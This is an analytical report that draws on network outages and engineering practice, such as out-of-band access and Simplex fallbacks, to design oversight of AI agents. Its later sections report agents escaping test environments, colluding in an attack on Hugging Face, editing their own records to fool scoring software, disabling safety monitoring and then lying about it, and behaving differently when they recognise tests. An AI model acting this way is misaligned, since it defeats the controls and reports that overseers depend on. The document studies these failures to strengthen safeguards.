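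Disclosure can take months even when a government is affected. Pearce mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the system was an OpenAI agent and that the breach happened in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September. If other companies using similar agents had known, they could have checked their own permissions during those months.

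A closer equivalent of the FCC's threshold would count the people affected by an agent's wrong actions and the time it took to correct them, whatever the cause. The unit would need adapting, because user minutes suit temporary interruptions to a service but don't measure permanent harms such as the leak of a medical record.

### Permission for one task at a time

It is better to set an AI agent's autonomy scenario by scenario than to give the agent one overall level. A company gains little from calling its agent "Level 4". It is more useful to decide, for example, that the agent may reset passwords without approval but may only propose deleting accounts, so that the agent has to earn each permission separately.

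A simple calculation shows how much record each one needs. If an agent fails at a task with probability p, the chance that it completes n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For an agent on an IT helpdesk, the results might be:

| Task | Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
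|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Give access to a shared folder | 60 | 4.9% |
| Delete an account | 3 | 63% |
| All tasks together | 1,063 | 0.3% |

The last row would make the agent look ready to delete accounts, although it has almost no record of deleting them. A company can probably accept a 0.3% failure rate for passwords, since a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time. It might want far more than 1,000 good cases before letting the agent delete accounts alone, or it might always require approval for deletions. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that somebody notices every failure.

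The record also has to count as failures any proposals that people rejected or corrected while they were still approving the agent's work. If a reviewer rejects one proposal in 20 and every approved action is correct, a log of completed actions would show no failures, but the failure rate without the reviewer would be about 5%.

Permissions should also end by default. Under NGMN's conditions, the agent would receive access to one account for one task and lose it when it finished the task. The wider permission to do that kind of task without approval would lapse if the company replaced the model or gave the agent new tools. After a serious error, the company could require human approval for that kind of task again without changing the agent's permissions for others.

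The case for this arrangement is based on an analogy with networks and on arithmetic. Telecom operators have only begun to use it with agents, and the evidence above includes no comparison between agents whose permissions grow with their track record and agents with fixed permissions.

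## Keeping people able to take control back

When an operator withdraws a system's permission to act, people have to take over its work. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a controller starts sending a whole city's traffic over a link that can't carry it. An alarm has to reach an engineer who is awake, unlike the alarms at Telstra that people checked only in business hours. The engineer needs an accurate picture of the network, including what the controller has changed in the past hour. The engineer also needs a working path to the routers, which Rogers's staff lacked in 2022, and a login that the routers will accept. Finally, the engineer has to know what to do, which usually takes practice.

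### How Facebook locked itself out

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day. The company keeps its data in large data centres and handles requests through smaller sites near its users. A private fibre network, called the backbone, connects the data centres and the smaller sites.

During routine maintenance at Facebook, someone issued a command to assess the backbone's capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. The title of a conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), describes the effect. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug. Facebook declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, so the exact command and bug remain unknown.

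The smaller sites also run Facebook's DNS servers, which advertise their own addresses to the internet over BGP and withdraw the advertisements if they can't reach the data centres. That is sensible when one site loses its connection, because users can go to another. This time every site lost its connection at once, so all the servers withdrew their advertisements, much as Optus's routers would later all disconnect themselves. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

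Engineers couldn't log in through the failed network, and their out-of-band access, which should not have depended on that network, was down too. Facebook didn't explain why in its account. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which are designed to be hard to enter. The routers there are hard to modify even with physical access, and activating the secure access procedures took more time.

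After the backbone was restored, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal load could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches, which hold copies of frequently used data. If a cache normally answers 95% of requests, an empty one passes all of them to the databases behind it, which then receive 20 times their usual load. Engineers had practised controlling the load in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had simulated losing the backbone, but the practice still helped, and the restart caused no further systemwide failures.

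Facebook argues that better everyday physical security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right, but if out-of-band access had worked, the trips to the data centres might have been unnecessary.

### A separate way into the network

Most operators manage their networks in-band, meaning that commands travel over the same links and routes they change. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)* (Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason) quotes an FCC report on an outage that shows the danger of this. Engineers realised almost immediately that they had misdiagnosed a problem, but they couldn't restore the link they had taken down because their remote tools relied on the paths they had just disabled.

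A physical out-of-band network avoids this by connecting to a separate management port on each device. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018) reports that many smaller providers and most other businesses can't afford a second network. A second network also gives attackers another way to reach every device, and it may fail with the main network if the two share a cable route, a DNS server or a login system. An operator can look for these shared dependencies by disconnecting one site from the main network and trying to log in through the second one.

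The autonomic control plane, published as RFC 8994, is a cheaper substitute that runs over the existing cables. Each device builds its part automatically:

1. It creates a virtual router with its own routing table, separate from the one for customers' traffic.
2. It takes its address from a digital certificate that the operator has issued, so the address doesn't depend on the device's configuration.
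3. It looks for neighbours on each physical link and checks their certificates.
4. It sets up an encrypted tunnel to each neighbour that passes.
5. It runs a routing protocol through the tunnels, so that engineers can reach any device from any other.

The tunnels still work if an engineer deletes every route for customers' traffic, and they leave very little for anyone to misconfigure. But a power failure or a cut through the only cable to a site disables both networks, and Eckert and Behringer concede that this design can never be as separate as a physical management network. The tunnels may also be slow, because devices often forward their packets in software.

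The everyday command to shut down a link can also cut off operators' access, because on most routers it switches the link off physically. Eckert and colleagues propose an "admin down" state that blocks customers' traffic but keeps the link on for management, and an extra check before anyone cuts the link they are logged in through. The drawbacks are higher power use on long fibre links and slower detection of the shutdown at the other end. Facebook hasn't disclosed whether the command in its outage left the links physically on, so we can't tell whether this design would have kept its engineers connected.

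The main security risk is that the control plane accepts any device with a valid certificate. An attacker who takes over one of the servers that enrol devices could admit hostile devices. The operator would then have to find every certificate issued since the break-in, which is hard without a central record.

### Emergency logins and tools

Operators can't use a path to a device if the login system is down. Cloudflare had two global outages in late 2025, and its *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide failure can block access to the tools needed to fix it. In the first outage, many customers who weren't already logged in also couldn't change their settings, because Cloudflare's login page used its bot-detection service, which had failed.

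Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures, which let certain people raise their own access rights in an emergency. According to Cloudflare, before the outages only a handful of people could use these procedures, which gave access to only some of the tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. More than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026, but Cloudflare doesn't report any times from it, so we can't tell how much faster a repair would now be.

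Each backup login also bypasses the normal security checks, and an attacker has more chances to steal one when more people hold them. An operator can make emergency rights expire after a few hours and set up an automatic alert to a second person whenever someone uses them. The alert must not depend on the failed network either.

Tools can depend in less obvious ways on the systems they repair. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, describes drills that cut power to a whole region of data centres without preparation. Meta's Twine software places programs on servers and starts them. Twine itself consists of several services, and if one of them needs another that only Twine can start, neither will start after a blackout. Meta now tests for such circular dependencies before new software goes live, and it keeps a separate recovery kit that can start Twine's services.

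While preparing for the drills, Meta found another fault. A signal to shut down services also shut down the software coordinating the process, which left other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets the coordinating software ignore that signal.

Drills are risky because cutting power to a working region can cause a real outage. Meta began with regions that had no users yet and with copies of working ones, then moved to its smallest live regions and finally to large ones. It accepted brief errors and some broken racks, but not lost data, permanent damage or lasting effects outside the region. Meta also warns that protecting against every possible loss takes engineers away from other work, and that elaborate safeguards may go off by mistake. An executive told SiliconANGLE (2016) that the drills produced surprises all the time and that restarting a data centre took much longer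 than shutting it down.

### The loss of human skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make people's work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. Those people then get little practice, yet have to take over when something goes wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. An experienced worker at a chemical plant adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, but after months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth.

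People also need to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that workers who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer just woken by an alarm has no such preparation. Experiments have found that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

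Good automation can also hide a growing fault. Suppose a link slowly loses capacity and a controller keeps moving traffic elsewhere. Customers notice nothing until the spare capacity runs out, and by then the engineer has few options. Bainbridge therefore recommends using software to monitor for unusual adjustments by the controller as well as bad results.

Bainbridge recommends regular manual work, even if only for a short part of each shift, and practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Facebook's recovery fits this advice, since its engineers used skills they had practiced in drills for other failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to intervene.

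Recent evidence from networks supports part of her argument. In tests by Asadli and colleagues, the best agent restored only about half of the broken network behaviour, so engineers would have to repair the rest. Asadli and colleagues also suggest human approval for high-risk changes, which helps only if the approver can still judge a configuration. During Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, software kept producing a faulty file. Staff stopped the software, inserted a known good file by hand and forced a restart (Cloudflare, 2025). These cases show that networks still need people for difficult repairs, but they don't measure whether engineers have become less skilled, so for networks that part of the argument rests on an analogy with process plants.

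### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture leaves less for people to do in an emergency. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then check whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

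Usually nobody can check so directly whether a controller's command is right, so the decision module tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the car can't brake in time.

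For a car whose fallback is to brake, the module must switch when the distance *d* to the wall satisfies:

d ≤ v × T + v² ÷ 2a

Here *v* is the car's top speed, *T* is the time between checks and *a* is how hard the car can brake. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop and may travel another 10 before the next check, so the module must brake at 35 metres.

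Sha lists three requirements: faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, those two must run on time, and the simple controller must work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash of the underlying operating system can defeat the scheme. *S3A* (2012) puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip, where malware in the complex controller can't reach them.

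The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its advanced flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a second controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can handle. One advantage for AI, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the safety proof.

Simplex limits the complex controller to what the simple one can handle. Suppose an AI controller spreads 150 gigabits per second over two links between two cities, each with a capacity of 100. Ordinary shortest-path routing would be a simple fallback, but it would put all the traffic on the shorter link, which would drop a third of it. The operator must either limit total traffic to 100 gigabits per second or use a fallback that drops less important traffic first. Belter and Głąbowski add that Simplex is harder to apply to telecom networks than to a single machine,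 because many controllers in separate domains depend on one another.

### Preparing to take over from an AI agent

Simplex needs certified limits of safe operation and a verified fallback. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on large AI models typically have neither. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt Simplex to AI agents, because they fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

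*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so no single layer of protection is enough. Simplex works without such a list because its decision module only has to detect states that are about to become unrecoverable, but nobody can define those states for an agent with a web browser and an email account.

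Existing adaptations of Simplex therefore offer weaker guarantees than the original. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate enforces the approval procedure, but its judgement that a change is safe is only probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), which tests language models' advice for industrial plants, also separates the model from an independent evaluator but does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

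The idea suits narrower jobs better. Suppose an agent orders saline for a hospital that uses 100 bags a day, and deliveries take two days. The fallback is a short program that orders a fixed amount. It can't find the best price, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a fallback needn't match the advanced controller's abilities. If separate software checks the stock once a day, it must switch to the fallback when 300 bags or fewer remain, to cover the two days until delivery and the day until the next check. This prevents a shortage, but the agent could still overpay, so the hospital also needs a separate spending limit.

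The agent must not be able to disable these protections, even by accident. A gateway between the agent and its tools can hold the passwords and record every call in a log the agent can't edit. Staff can then stop the agent by closing the gateway, without the agent's cooperation. Facebook's outage suggests that if an agent manages the company's login system, staff should be able to close the gateway without using that system. The argument for this design is an analogy with networks and with *S3A*'s separate chip.

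Staff also need to know what the agent has left unfinished. The gateway could keep a list of open tasks, such as an order that the agent has placed but not paid for. To keep their skills, staff could always handle a random 5% of cases, plus some difficult ones chosen for practice. The company could also stop the agent without warning a few times a year. This takes staff time and makes some customers wait longer. If the agent handles 2,000 cases a day and the remaining staff can handle only 200, the company also has to decide before an emergency which 200 come first.

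### When people are too slow

Bainbridge herself wrote that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Preparing people to take over from such software may therefore seem pointless.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight that supports her argument. An F-16 student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Without that system, the instructor could not have prevented a crash, despite being alert and seeing the danger.

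But this system only had to save the aircraft from a danger seconds away. Facebook's backbone also failed too fast for anyone to intervene, but the repair took hours, and people had to find the cause and control the restart. The objection therefore holds against having people review every fast action, but not against letting them take over once software has stopped the immediate harm.

Designers can also slow an agent down where speed isn't essential. If an agent makes ten payments a second and an engineer takes five minutes to respond to an alarm, 3,000 payments will go out before the engineer responds. If the bank holds each payment for ten minutes, the engineer can still cancel all of them. An agent that blocks attacks on a network can't wait that long, so it needs automatic limits. Bainbridge advised against building a system whose failures develop within seconds if no reliable automatic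 response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

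## How AI agents differ from networks as things to supervise

Network management practices rest on assumptions about routers that may not be true of AI agents. An engineer can look up what a router should do, list what it can do and usually measure whether the result is right. They can also assume that an ordinary fault won't change because someone is looking for it.

### Learned behaviour

Router makers write their software from published specifications. BGP's specification covers what a router should do when a neighbour withdraws a route, so if a router does something else, engineers can call it a fault, trace it to particular lines of code and correct them. Developers instead produce a language model by training it on text, examples and feedback, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A developer may publish a description of how the model should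 behave, but training only approximates that behaviour.

Software written to a specification can also surprise people, as Google's unused code did when it processed a policy with blank fields, but engineers could find and fix that code. With an agent, any email, web page or instruction might trigger similarly unexpected behavior, and there is no line of code to correct. A new version of the model can also change how the agent behaves on tasks the developer didn't mean to affect.

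Agents may behave differently even in similar situations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.) A reader's comment on the LessWrong version quotes a passage about an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The agents ran on several models and had read different messages, so the difference wasn't necessarily random. Still, an engineer who had watched only the agent that refused would have had no warning of what the others did.

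A company may change an agent's model, instructions and the material it reads within a week. This weakens every practice that relies on the agent's record, such as releasing it in stages or extending its permissions after a run of successes. Practices that apply to the agent's output, such as verification and rollback, are unaffected.

A company could test whether this distrust of past records is excessive by measuring failure rates for each kind of task before and after many model updates. If the old rates predicted the new ones about as well as they do for router software, repeating every trial would waste time.

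### A wider range of actions

An agent with a browser and a shell can do much of what a person can do at a computer, while a router can do little with a packet except forward, alter or drop it.

Network verifiers cope with vast numbers of packet headers by grouping those that routers treat alike. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 30 steps has 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, before counting the values it passes to each tool. A verifier could cope with that many too if it could group sequences that have the same effect. The main problem is that nobody knows how to form such groups when the sequences involve emails and web pages, and rule checks on single tool calls don't provide them.

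An agent may also be able to reach more systems than the company intended. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents escaped restricted test environments and tampered with company systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents got into the systems of other companies besides Hugging Face, including a customer of Modal Labs. A faulty router, by contrast, doesn't search for a way round a filter. Counting only an agent's official permissions may therefore underestimate its blast radius, because the agent may find a flaw in the barriers.

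This difference weakens advance proof and verified fallbacks the most. It has the least effect on limits enforced by a separate service, such as a cap on payments, provided the agent can't alter that service or use another one.

Either judgement could be wrong. Researchers might build a model of a shell or browser that predicts harmful sequences of actions as reliably as Batfish predicts how a network forwards traffic, and proof in advance would then work for agents too. Companies would have to trust tool limits less if agents restricted to a few narrow tools kept getting past those limits in tests.

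### Results that are hard to measure

A probe counts late packets in the same way before and after a software update. People who review advice may not be so consistent. Suppose an agent answers tax questions, and a company tries a new version on some of its customers:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 10% | 15% |
| Share of wrong answers that reviewers notice | 20% | 10% |
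| Error rate that the company records | 2% | 1.5% |

The new version makes more mistakes but writes more persuasively, so reviewers miss more of them. The company concludes that the new version is better and releases it to everyone. Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all find the same passages convincing.

Assurance, trial releases, automatic repair and permissions earned through a good record all need a trustworthy measure of failure, so they are much weaker when agents give advice or do research. Limits on access still work, because a company can keep the tax agent from filing returns even if it cannot grade the agent's advice. The company can also still hold an action for a day, but the delay is useful only if someone can recognise a mistake in that time.

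The company could test this judgement by comparing the reviewers' scores with the tax authority's later decisions. If the scores predicted the decisions closely for both versions, the company could treat tax advice much like a measurable network service.

### Agents that react to supervision

An AI agent may act differently if it reads text suggesting that someone is testing it or will inspect its work. A cut fibre, by contrast, stays cut whether or not anyone sends a test packet through it. Checks can affect a network, as they did when AWS's health tests fell behind, but they do so by adding load.

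In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did extensive research on altering their own records because they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the expectation alone changed what the agents did. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained altered passages, though every alteration they saw was small. The figure is uncertain because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

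In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI says this could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly and weren't trying to escape supervision, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

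Some of the evidence fits over-persistence. Both agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, which looks like a misreading. The false denial seems more suspicious, but Smyth and colleagues found that agents also make false claims about file reviews, which have nothing to do with monitoring. But both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. In *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) reports that one of them first concluded that its instructions didn't cover safety alerts and then reversed itself.

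OpenAI plans three kinds of test to find out whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. It will examine the models' internal activity, restart agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, and compare pairs of similar tasks. For example, two tasks might be identical except that a safety monitor is in the agent's way in one and an equally inconvenient piece of ordinary software is in the other. If agents removed the monitor in 12 of 200 runs and the ordinary software in 11 of 200, they would probably just be too persistent. If they removed the ordinary software only once in 200 runs, their choice would probably depend on something about monitoring itself.

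If the agent misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones might largely solve the problem, but they would be a poor defence against a tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, the company has lost some of its monitoring and needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations of high-stakes work in which agents built on leading models secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Researchers designed these scenarios, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use. Mislabelling matters for supervision because companies also use language models to review agents' work.

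### Why a passed test counts for less

Suppose an agent fails at a fraction *p* of its real tasks, but recognises a fraction *r* of tests and never fails those. The failure rate in testing will then be:

Observed rate = (1 − r) × p

If an agent fails at 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, testers will see failures in only 0.2% of tests. Completing 1,000 tests without a failure would normally put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but for this agent the real rate could be up to 3%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. Testers usually don't know what share of tests an agent recognises, so they can't correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

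This weakens gates that use staged tests, trial releases that the agent can identify as trials, and any monitor that relies on records the agent can edit. Checks on real work are more reliable, especially if the company chooses which cases to check after the agent has finished, because the agent can't know while working which ones will be chosen. For example, the company might pick 5% of last week's refunds at random and compare them with the bank's records.

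The agent must not be able to alter those records. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat agents' transcripts and other outputs as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. It also notes that current AI systems seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

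Researchers could test whether this suspicion is justified by giving agents matching tasks with a visible monitor, a hidden one and none. If many different models behaved the same way in all three conditions, even on long and realistic tasks, passing a test would be nearly as good evidence about an agent as about a router. Supervisors could also place too much trust in checking real work afterwards, which would be less reliable than it seems if agents learned to falsify records in systems they had no permission to change.

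### Networks also contain hostile components

Operators have long dealt with equipment that reports false information. A network can falsely announce over BGP that it can reach someone else's addresses, by mistake or to intercept traffic, and neighbouring routers may accept the claim. Many operators therefore compare announcements with signed records of which network may originate each block of addresses. This check catches false claims of origin, but a dishonest operator can still announce a false path that ends at the rightful owner.

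An attacker may take over a router and make it report that all is well. Operators can compare its traffic counts with its neighbours', limit which other devices it can control, and replace its software with a clean copy. EvidenceNet, however, assumes that routers don't give false readings. Operators' experience with routers supports, though only by analogy, treating an AI agent's report as one piece of evidence among several and giving the agent as little access as possible.

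A mathematical theory also covers components that lie. Suppose three computers have to agree on whether to make a change. A tells B to go ahead and C to stop. B truthfully tells C that A said to go ahead. C now has conflicting messages and can't tell whether A or B is lying. Computer scientists have proved that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may lie. That means at least four members for one possible liar and ten for three.

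The result doesn't help if more than *f* members lie, as copies of one language model might. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive the scoring software, so a vote among them would have been worthless. A company could measure how often agents fail together by giving two of them the same difficult tasks. If each fails 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both should fail on only 0.25% of the tasks. If both fail on 4%, the second agent adds little as a check on the first. A joint failure rate close to 0.25% would support comparing agents much as operators compare routers, at least for tasks of that kind.

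Once engineers reinstall clean software on a hostile router and close the hole the attacker used, they can usually trust it again, but restarting an agent brings back the same model with the same tendencies. An attacker also normally has to break into a router before changing anything, whereas a company gives its agent a valid login and asks it to make changes. In this respect, a dishonest employee may be a closer comparison. Precautions against hostile equipment therefore transfer best when they limit harm or supply independent evidence, and less well when they rely on finding and replacing one bad component.

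### Failures that ordinary practice could have reduced

An agent can cause harm without trying to avoid supervision. Narrower access for the agent would have made the Kiro incident impossible, for instance. Even the Hugging Face incident involved errors that a network engineer would recognise.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 198 of the 989 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident. Those 198 were 20% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time to solve it.

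A limit on attempts, like the stop condition in a self-healing loop, might therefore have prevented much of the trouble. Testers could also have removed broken tasks or let agents report that a task seemed impossible. But the broken tasks explain only why agents looked for another way to get a passing score, not why hundreds of them attacked another company, some after recognising that this was outside their assigned task.

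OpenAI also missed warnings. Axios reports that a security monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, 11 days before the agents began communicating. Telstra's staff had noticed a time server behaving oddly months before it disrupted the network. Better follow-up of alarms would help even if an agent is trying to hide something, as long as some evidence still triggers the alarm. OpenAI said in its account in Fortune that these agents ran without the kind of safeguards it uses for public models, so the incident is weaker evidence about the agents its customers use.

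The October cases also exposed a gap in monitoring coverage. OpenAI said it had seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched other work that wasn't monitored. Neither of the two October runs stopped automatically, and neither received the severity rating that immediately alerts the security team. Zorz reports that OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for every category of work and to shut down any work that lacks it. This plan resembles AT&T's search for other equipment that lacked proper controls. The requirement should work whether an agent leaves monitoring out by accident or on purpose, provided the agent can't change the requirement.

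Monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. The system monitors some types of request but doesn't automatically stop them, and it neither monitors nor stops one other type. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

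A company could test whether ordinary practice reduces such failures by rerunning similar tasks with working alarms, limits on attempts and a way for agents to give up. If agents tampered with records as often as before, ordinary errors would have been a smaller part of the cause than the figures suggest.

### Whether safeguards or limited ability keep risk low

An agent may have a clean record because it has no tendency to cause serious harm, because it lacks the ability to do so secretly, or because safeguards stop it. Anthropic assesses each of these separately in its risk report. It considers strong covert abilities unlikely and severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims that people did not intend) very unlikely, and it thinks most such threats are likely to be mitigated.

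METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

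The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They offer informed criticism of the evidence but didn't test the safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

A simplified calculation shows why the source of safety matters. Suppose serious harm requires an agent to attempt it, to have the necessary ability and to get past the safeguards. With invented figures, two companies might have the same risk today:

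| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent would attempt harm | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it has the ability | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards would then fail | 50% | 1% |
| Risk today | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if the chance of ability is 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Both companies would probably have clean records. But if the next model is much more capable, Company A's risk rises 50-fold, while Company B's stays the same. This calculation may understate Company B's risk, because a more capable model might also be better at defeating safeguards.

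Engineers can test a backup network link by disconnecting the main one and seeing whether traffic still gets through. A company can test its safeguards on AI agents by instructing a capable model to evade them in a controlled environment and counting how often it succeeds, but the result is harder to interpret. If the model fails, the safeguards may be strong, or the model may lack the skill or not be trying its hardest. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

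This difference weakens any argument that an agent needs no stronger safeguards because nothing has gone wrong so far, but not the case for limiting access or keeping actions reversible. It would be better evidence if safeguards kept catching planted misconduct across several generations of models while separate tests confirmed that each generation was better at concealment than the last. Safeguards would then deserve more of the credit for a clean record than METR's reviewers gave them in 2026.
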